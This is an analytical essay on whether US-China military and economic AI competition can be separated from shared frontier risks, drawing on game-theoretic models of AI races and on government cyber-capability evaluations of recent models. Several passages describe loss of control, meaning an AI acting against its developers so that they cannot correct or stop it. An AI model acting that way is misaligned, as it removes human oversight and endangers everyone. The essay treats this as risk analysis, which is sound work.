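# Can military and economic AI competition be separated from the shared risks of frontier AI?

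## Two contests between the same rivals, and what it would mean to separate them

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants an edge in weapons and intelligence gathering and a larger share of world markets, and a gain for one can be a loss for the other. Both also face dangers from the most capable AI systems, and a bad enough accident with one would harm both countries, whoever built the system. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the two states can cooperate against those dangers while they go on competing.

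The rivalry contains two contests. The *near-term contest* is over military and economic uses of AI that exist now or are close, and each side watches its position relative to the other. It covers weapons, intelligence, cyber operations, chips and markets. In the *frontier contest*, each state chooses between racing and restraint in developing the most capable systems, where a disaster would harm both sides. People doubt that governments can handle the two contests separately because both involve the same companies and often the same models.

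### What each contest looks like

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), national security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, described the near-term contest as a race for leadership in military, intelligence and commercial applications and a race to get other countries to adopt American or Chinese models. He expected both races to heat up.

Chips are the clearest example. Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to widen the American lead. According to Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, the controls slowed China's progress in closing the gap but also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the chips they had. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and by their account it outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing power. President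 Trump called the release a wake-up call for the American industry, but also said that Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's efficiencies. Both remarks can be true, because the United States could gain from R1 while losing ground to China. In the autumn of 2025, China imposed its own controls on exports of the rare earths that chipmakers need.

The frontier contest is over AI systems that do not yet exist, or exist only in part. Developers describe these as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every economically or strategically important domain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the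 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that many Americans believe a race is already under way. The paper also judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, belief in the frontier contest is much stronger in the United States than in China, and Washington can still choose whether to start it in earnest.

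### Relative and absolute gains

Political scientists debated when rivals can cooperate throughout the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the vocabulary for the present question comes from that debate. A state's *absolute gain* from an agreement is what it gets, and its *relative gain* is what it gets compared with its rival. Liberal institutionalists held that states mostly pursue absolute gains, and that international institutions can help them do so by making cheating harder. Realists replied that no world government protects a state from its neighbours, so it has to worry about what a partner might do with a larger share.

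Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the realist case. He drew on Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the time, who had written that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" If two states divide a gain two to one, the state with the larger share can use it to damage the other. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they fear falling behind, even if they do not want supremacy.

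He put the idea into a utility function:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is a positive number measuring how sensitive the state is to a gap between them. Lieshout (1992) gives a worked example in *Neo-institutional realism*. An agreement would bring a state 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If k is 0.7, U is 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, and the state barely has reason to sign. If k is 1, U is −10 and the state refuses, forgoing a gain of 25 units.

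Everything therefore depends on k, which Grieco compared to a term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races that measures how much one state fears another. He expected k to be small between allies but never quite zero. According to an unsigned online summary of his article (2021), he also expected little cooperation where gains in one area carry over into another, as when industrial gains strengthen an army. AI is close to a textbook case of such carryover.

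Lieshout objected that Grieco had neglected the status quo, meaning what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state may loathe that an ally will gain far more than it does from their alliance, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. This objection also bears on the frontier AI contest.

Two other scholars then asked when relative gains block cooperation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a game-theoretic model in which a state's concern for relative gains follows from the constraints it faces rather than from an assumed preference for staying ahead. One such constraint is how much the state would lose by fighting, since a larger share of the gains is worth less to a rival that is deterred from using it in war. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, gives the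 rule of thumb that cooperation is unlikely where states would lose little by fighting, and possible where they would lose enough to prevent conflict.

By that reasoning, two nuclear powers should be fairly relaxed about each other's gains. But Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry advanced AI might neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Even so, a government that fears the possibility has reason to care more about who is ahead.

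*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that relative gains do impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma (a game set out below), and less still once there are more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why a state might be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of competitors did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

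That result is less reassuring for AI than for trade. Sullivan calls the United States and China the world's only AI superpowers, and Snidal agreed with the realists about contests between two states.

A blunter criticism is that the debate over absolute and relative gains was badly posed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist's blog post, takes up R. Harrison Wagner's argument that when two states divide a good worth fighting over, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other, whatever benefits come later. On this view, one should look at what states are dividing, because it makes little sense to ask which kind of gain they pursue in general. In the near-term contest there is plenty to divide, such as market share or a military lead, but it is much harder to say what the United States and China would be dividing if they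 jointly avoided a disaster.

### Two small games

Game theorists use payoff tables to show how such situations differ. In the tables below, each state chooses to cooperate or defect. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, but they only rank the outcomes.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

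| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Liberal institutionalists hope that repeated interaction will encourage cooperation. Over three rounds, mutual defection brings each side 6 and mutual cooperation brings 9, so a state that expects many more rounds has future gains to protect. The blog post makes the good point that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. If governments believe that, the prospect of later rounds will not restrain them much.

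In a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3s and the 4s have changed places, but this creates a different problem. Neither side wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. Cooperation can still fail if either side doubts the other, because a state that cooperates alone gets 1, the worst payoff in the table. Inspections and reassurance help a great deal here. They do not help by themselves in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each side would defect even if it were certain that the other would cooperate.

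Grieco's formula connects the two tables. Suppose the stag hunt gives the absolute payoffs, and each state also cares about the gap between its own payoff and the other's. Mutual cooperation is still worth 4 to A, because the payoffs are equal. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 3 − k(1 − 3), which is 3 + 2k. Once k exceeds one half, that is more than 4, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The two states could therefore want the same thing from AI safety and still fail to get it, purely because each cares how it does relative to the other. Which table better describes an AI race depends on how bad a disaster would be and how much a winner would gain, and modellers have made very different assumptions about both.

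### The dangers the rivals share

Sullivan lists several dangers that he thinks the two governments must discuss, among them three that recur throughout the literature.

Misuse by non-state groups is the most familiar shared risk. Terrorists might use AI to paralyse infrastructure or to design biological weapons that evade detection or treatment. Brundage and Werner point out that the rivals increase this danger as they progress, because each advance at the frontier makes such systems easier for others to replicate. Their example is a rogue actor who adapts a language model to biochemistry and uses it to invent a pathogen.

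The two armed forces together create the danger of accidental military escalation. Sullivan writes that as they adopt AI, people have less time to make decisions, and an automated system could start a conflict that nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments might each overrate their own strength and go to war expecting to win, or one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues also fear that states might let AI make launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

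Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the new element in an AI race. Past arms races already carried the risks of being overtaken and of war, but the winner could not be defeated by its own weapon.

Loss of control also comes closest to a *shared catastrophe*, an outcome so bad for both rivals that neither would accept it to gain an advantage over the other. A terrorist attack usually strikes one country, and a cynical government might tolerate some risk of attacks that would mostly fall on its rival. Escalation could lead to a nuclear war that ruins both, but states have long used the risk of war to put pressure on each other. Lieshout quotes two scholars of crisis bargaining, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who called the threat of war "the ultimate form of political pressure".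 A government that gets its way by frightening the other side has some reason to keep the danger alive. It is hard to see how anyone could use a superintelligence that nobody controls to put pressure on a rival. If it destroyed or disempowered both states, W and V in Grieco's formula would be equally low, and k would multiply a gap of zero. This is also the situation in Lieshout's example of the common enemy.

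The argument holds only for a loss of control on a very large scale, and only for governments that believe one could happen. A smaller incident might hurt one country alone. Sullivan notes that some people see AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect a superintelligence explosion within a few years. A leader who holds the first view sees no shared threat. Even a leader who holds the second view faces only some chance of disaster, and might take that risk if the gain looks large enough.

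### Three senses of "separate"

People who say that the two contests can or cannot be separated often mean different things. There are at least three:

- *Separate payoffs*: success in one contest does not change the stakes in the other. A state that raced ahead at the frontier would win no advantage in weapons or markets by doing so.
- *Separate rules*: an agreement can restrict one contest and leave the other alone. The two governments could limit the most dangerous development work, for instance, while their companies and armed forces went on using existing AI as they pleased.
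- *Separate bargaining*: talks on one contest survive trouble in the other. A quarrel over chip exports would not end a dialogue on loss of control.

Two contests can have separate rules even when their payoffs are linked. During the Cold War, as Brundage and Werner recall, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear advantage and for reactor customers while also signing arms control agreements and setting up hotlines. The payoffs were never separate, since any limit on missiles directly affected the military balance, but the rules were separate enough to work. Sullivan thinks this was easier with nuclear technology than it will be with AI, because a fairly clear line runs between a power station and a bomb and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience in policing it, whereas the same AI model can speed up research and help to kill people. Even Brundage and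 Werner, who favour an agreement with China, reject any scheme in which the two states would compete on all capabilities and share all safety work, because capabilities and safety are "deeply intertwined" in practice.

The mismatch can run the other way. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a nuclear launch triggered by a faulty AI system, so the payoffs on that issue are about as separate as they ever get. A rule requiring humans to make the launch decision would leave nearly all other uses of AI unaffected. Yet either government could still cancel a meeting about the issue to protest a new tariff.

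## How gains in one contest change the incentives in the other

A government with little interest in superintelligence might still race at the frontier because doing so also brings better weapons and richer companies. The *spillover* is the advantage a state gains in the near-term contest by racing in the frontier contest. The larger it is, the harder two rivals will find it to hold back, even if both fear a disaster. Its size depends on how readily frontier AI turns into military and commercial advantage, but we can work out what different sizes would imply.

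### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back at the frontier. A catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 100. Its probability is 0 if neither races, 10% if one does and 15% if both do. A state that races alone gains g in the near-term contest, and its rival loses g. If both race, these gains and losses cancel.

| | B restrains | B races |
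|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −g − 10, g − 10 |
| A races | g − 10, −g − 10 | −15, −15 |

If B restrains, A compares 0 with g − 10, so it races only if g is above 10. If B races, A compares −g − 10 with −15, so it races only if g is above 5. B faces the same choice, which leaves three cases:

- With g below 5, restraint is the dominant strategy. Each state does better by holding back whatever the other does.
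- With g between 5 and 10, the game is a stag hunt. Each state restrains only if it expects the other to.
- With g above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get −15, when they could have had 0.

The upper limit of 10 is the expected loss from racing alone, and the lower limit of 5 is the extra expected loss that a second racer adds. A state whose rival is racing already faces a 10% risk. Joining the race adds only 5 to its expected loss, so a smaller spillover is enough to make racing worthwhile.

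The payoffs are therefore separate when g is small, however intense the rivalry. Suppose A has a lead in world markets worth 50, which it keeps whatever happens at the frontier. Adding 50 to each of A's payoffs does not change its choices. Two states can compete fiercely over weapons and markets and still restrain themselves at the frontier, provided that racing there would not change who wins those contests.

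Whether a spillover is small depends on the expected cost of a catastrophe. If the risk fell to 2% with one racer and 3% with two, and everything else stayed the same, the limits would fall to 1 and 2. A spillover of 7, which gave a stag hunt before, would then give a prisoner's dilemma, although nothing about weapons or markets had changed.

A concern for relative gains strengthens the incentive to race. A lone racer gains g from the spillover and ends up 2g ahead of its rival. Grieco's formula adds k times that lead to the racer's own gain, where k is its sensitivity to relative gains, so the spillover has the effect of g(1 + 2k). If k is one half, a g of 6 has the same effect as a g of 12 would without that concern, and the game is no longer a stag hunt.

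### When a pause serves each state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each of two states' own interest. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but anyone can check the paper's mathematics.

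The model has four variables. The *capability gap* is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and a high σ brings the two sides' chances of winning closer to equal.

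Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15% probability of catastrophe for both. W has much the same role here as g in the illustration. It depends partly on how hostile the two states are and how fast a win turns into military advantage.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes:

- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause.
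- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's head start more than it fears disaster.
- *Trust*: both would rather pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The appendix derives the thresholds that divide them. Let s be the safety level of a racing state (0.85), let B be (1 − s)/σ, the boost that racing gives, and let Q be the probability that the rival wins when both make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

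C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and pauses even though its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

For two evenly matched states, Q is one half, and the formulas give these results:

| | Both race | Trust problem | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
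| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

When W is 1, a state that loses safely gets 0. A government that thinks extinction is no worse than subordination to its rival therefore has a C of 0, and it races. It will consider a pause only if it thinks loss of control is considerably worse than defeat.

Reducing the winner's advantage, W, helps in both cases because W multiplies the main term in each formula. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable. Uncertainty also helps, because competitors gain less from cutting corners when luck matters more.

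Subversion appears only when one side has a clear lead. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Reassurance from the frontrunner would make no difference at this gap, because the laggard is racing to win rather than out of fear of being cheated.

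In the utility function, when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects its payoff of 1. "Pause" here is therefore closer to slow, careful development by both sides than to a ban. A frontrunner that pauses keeps its 88% chance of winning, and it would presumably be less willing to sign a treaty under which nobody won.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but think it is growing because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, American polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. This evidence shows that worry has spread, though mostly among researchers and Western publics. It is also at least as much about how *likely* people think a disaster is, which the model fixes at 15%, as about how *bad* they think it would be, which C measures.

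A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Suppose winning is worth W, and losing control does harm D and happens with probability q. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, and a state facing a restrained rival will build only if this is positive. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, though they run companies and the players in these models are governments.

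### A state that only wants to survive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence from the assumptions of those who favor it. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They usually also assume that states care above all about their own survival, a view that political scientists call defensive realism. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what racing would be like if they were true.

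Some argue that an American bid for decisive military superiority through AI would be disastrous. If the United States were about to gain an advantage big enough to cancel out nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to attack its data centres and chip plants first. They might hold off if they could keep pace by stealing the research, but then the United States would not gain the advantage. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The system would probably have to improve very fast to give such a lead, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even success would give the few people in charge a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

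If all this is right, a state prefers joint restraint even to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a joint race 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their table makes sense only with the column player's number read first.)

Fear of extinction may not be enough by itself to stop a country from building superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Stopping them would require persuading them that China is unlikely to build one.

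How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In the g example, the required probability is (g − 5)/5 when g is between 5 and 10, which gives 20% when g is 6 and 80% when g is 9. Two states with much to gain in the near-term contest would need far better inspections to reach the same agreement about the frontier.

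The assumption of defensive realism matters more than it seems. A state that wants only to survive does not care about gaining g but still fears losing it. In the illustration, such a state would get −10 from racing alone, however large g was, so the game could never become a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains the same result in other terms. Making losing worse never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gives up joint restraint only for what it could win.

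Probably no great power wants only to survive. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which sounds like more than survival. They also treat the benefit of racing as arriving all at once, arguing that gradual progress would not produce a decisive advantage because other states could keep up. That is plausible, but a state need not dominate the world to find racing worthwhile. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers a case where the United States races for a decisive advantage and fails to get one. It might still gain more bargaining power or much better odds in a war with China, as well as inventions made along the way. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma leaves out these spillovers.

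Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. A large g would cast doubt on whether the two can be separated in this way.

### Gains that arrive along the way

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), adds these earlier gains to the model. It begins with a single round in which two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both countries lose c because of the added danger.

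Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and both countries can settle on the baseline pace. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 20.

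Restraint is never dominant in this model, however large c is. One country's acceleration already causes the full loss, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. In the g example, this would be like a risk of 10% whether one country raced or both did, and the lower limit of 5 would fall to zero.

Then Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does *not* arrive, and in that case both collect an interim return on their investment. Let C now stand for what each earns in such a round if both keep to the baseline, and F for what a country earns by accelerating alone. If countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

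[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The left side covers the frontier contest and the right side the near-term one. With the numbers above and a c of 20, the second bracket on the left is −4, which favours restraint. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, so that p is 0.5, restraint holds as long as F exceeds C by less than 4. But if p is 0.9, restraint breaks down once F exceeds C by about 0.44. A modest commercial edge from accelerating is then enough to end restraint that the danger of AGI alone would have supported.

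The further off AGI seems, the more the near-term contest determines what happens at the frontier. In this version of the model, a distant danger mostly gives governments more rounds in which to earn money by not agreeing, rather than time to reach an agreement.

Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other did. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first then gets F only once. If AGI is a long way off, restraint depends on whether C exceeds D, the return when both accelerate. This condition is much easier to meet if the near-term contest is only about position, because two countries that speed up together keep the same relative position. It is harder to meet if faster AI makes both economies more productive, because each country might then prefer a joint race to joint restraint,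 at least until AGI arrived.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar in a model of two firms. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, up to a maximum speed of 1. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a constant speed v, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

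If that risk is constant, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown when it is below (1 − v)(α − β), in the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. An endless race is not an equilibrium when the risk is above (1 − v)α. Between these two cutoffs, either a slowdown or a race could happen, much as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If α rises, both cutoffs rise, so it takes a greater risk to slow the firms down. But if β rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25. When each firm's progress does more damage to the other, they gain less by racing together, so a joint slowdown becomes attractive at a lower risk. There is therefore more room for a bargain when one side's gain is the other's loss than when both profit from speed, as long as each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can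 hide their newest models for a time.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### If the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI takes everything, and a catastrophe hits both players equally, whoever caused it. Because a player would suffer the same loss as leader or follower, the loss cancels out of the decision to go first, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter either player.

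In the g example, suppose B is certain to race and A's joining in would add nothing to the risk. A then gets −g − 10 if it holds back and −10 if it races. Because the 10 appears in both payoffs, A races for any positive g, and would still do so if the 10 were 1,000.

Tan says that a worse catastrophe enlarges the "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected result is a loss. The region grows because players deploy under the same conditions as before, but a worse disaster means that more of those deployments have an expected loss.

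Tan contrasts his work with that of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins. In his model, the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. They therefore disagree largely about which situation the United States and China are in. As of early 2025, Mateusz had found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would pursue an AI that brought world domination, and thought the party was mostly interested in particular applications. If that is still true, the two governments could avoid the race Tan assumes, though believing in it might be enough to start it.

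One of his remedies is to share the prize. If the loser is guaranteed a large enough part of the winner's gains, each side has less reason to deploy first, and the suicide region closes. This amounts to shrinking g by agreement. He also proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, which raises the private cost of unsafe deployment.

### When the two governments disagree about the danger

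In all these models, both players have the same view of the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact. Their 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Katzke and Futerman assume rational and well-informed states. The first two groups leave differing beliefs to future work.

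The g example suggests that one government's doubts about the risk can be enough to start a race. Suppose g is 7. One government puts the risk at 10% with one racer and 15% with two, so it faces a stag hunt and would restrain itself if its rival did. The other puts the risk at 2% and 3%, so racing is its best choice whatever its rival does. If the cautious government knows this, it races too, even though it thinks the race is unsafe.

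When g is 3, the sceptic still races, but the cautious government holds back regardless. It loses 3 in the near-term contest and bears what it believes is a 10% risk of catastrophe. This looks like Subversion, except that the two states are equally capable and differ only in their beliefs.

Two cautious governments can also fail to hold back. If each suspects the other of being a sceptic, then with a g of 7, each must see at least a 40% chance that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Inspections might show that a rival is complying today, but not that it fears the danger. Exchanging evidence about the danger could therefore be as useful as counting chips. Abraham and colleagues likewise think that cooperation depends on common knowledge of the risks. But a government hoping to slow its rival has an obvious motive to exaggerate them, and its rival knows this.

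People who share a worry about AI may fear different outcomes. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to set conditions for allowing AI systems to design their own successors. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that the whole group was sceptical about going ahead, but that the conditions they proposed ranged from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests. He thinks the proposals differed so widely because participants were imagining different outcomes, from a much more powerful version of today's AI to a system whose thinking people could not follow at all. If this group could not agree on what it feared, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to arrive at the same percentage for the risk.

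The near-term contest also remains when governments disagree about superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still gain g by building better models, so it might take part in a frontier race that it doesn't believe exists.

### What one payoff table hides

The models differ in where they put the near-term contest. Roussel and colleagues include it in W, along with hostility and everything else that makes winning valuable. Abraham and colleagues include it in A and B in their one-round model. They acknowledge that this combines the returns from developing AGI, spreading it and adopting it, and that the United States may care more about the most advanced AI models while China cares more about getting them into wide use.

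That difference could change the result. Suppose one state would gain 12 by racing, at its rival's expense, while the rival would gain only 4 because its advantages come mostly from using existing models. If the other numbers in the illustration stay the same, the first state will race and the second will hold back, whatever the other does. This is not a race in the usual sense, and it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Reassuring the first state about its rival's intentions would not stop it from racing, because fear of its rival is not why it races. To change its choice, something would have to reduce its gain from racing.

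A single table also assumes that each country has one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government wants to win the next election as well as secure the country. An AI company collects profits from a better model soon after release, while everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe. The spillover may therefore look much larger to the people making the decisions than to the country as a whole.

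The tables' most serious omission for separating the contests is that they offer only two moves. They leave out the state that caps its largest training runs but keeps spreading existing AI as fast as it likes. Roussel and colleagues suggest a third option, in which development continues with more attention to safety, but this still treats the two contests as one. To represent separate rules, a model would need to give each state a choice in each contest and then calculate how much of g remains once the cap is in place.

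## How frontier AI becomes military and commercial advantage

Nobody has measured the spillover, called g in the example above, but it is smaller than the total value of AI to an army or an economy. A state that holds back at the frontier keeps the models it already has, so it gives up only what newer models would have added, and only until it gets something as good. The near-term contest also affects the frontier, because ordinary customers pay for much of the computing power that goes into the next model.

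The best reason to expect a large spillover is that developers no longer build a separate system for each job. The same model can write software for an insurance company, look for weaknesses in an enemy's software or summarise intercepted messages. A company that trains a better model improves all these abilities together, whether or not it intends any military use.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence, because government testers measure this ability directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI chose a long sequence because real intrusions can take human experts days or weeks, and tests of single skills don't measure the difficulty of combining them. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic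 released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 on the same budget.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models then beat that trend as well. The longest estimates rest on only six tasks, and the simulated networks had no defenders. We can therefore be more confident that the models are improving quickly than that they could break into a well-run company.

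On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the company's safety policy, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

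The security company Irregular was more cautious. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened".

By December, AISI had results from a tougher test, Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

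Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British corporate networks on their own.

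Intelligence agencies have obvious uses for such a model, and those in the developer's own country may get it first. In spring 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, was among the few federal bodies with access. CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, had none. The British government's AISI also had access for its tests. A rival government such as China's is unlikely to get a model that an American developer is withholding, unless it steals it.

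Some of the benefit does not come at a rival's expense. An American bank that uses Astra to find and repair security flaws in its own systems becomes safer, and China loses nothing unless its spies were relying on those flaws. If both countries mostly used new models this way, the spillover would look more like ordinary economic progress than a military lead. But governments rarely know what their rivals' intelligence agencies are doing, so they may well assume those rivals are using the models offensively.

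### Frontier models in the armed forces

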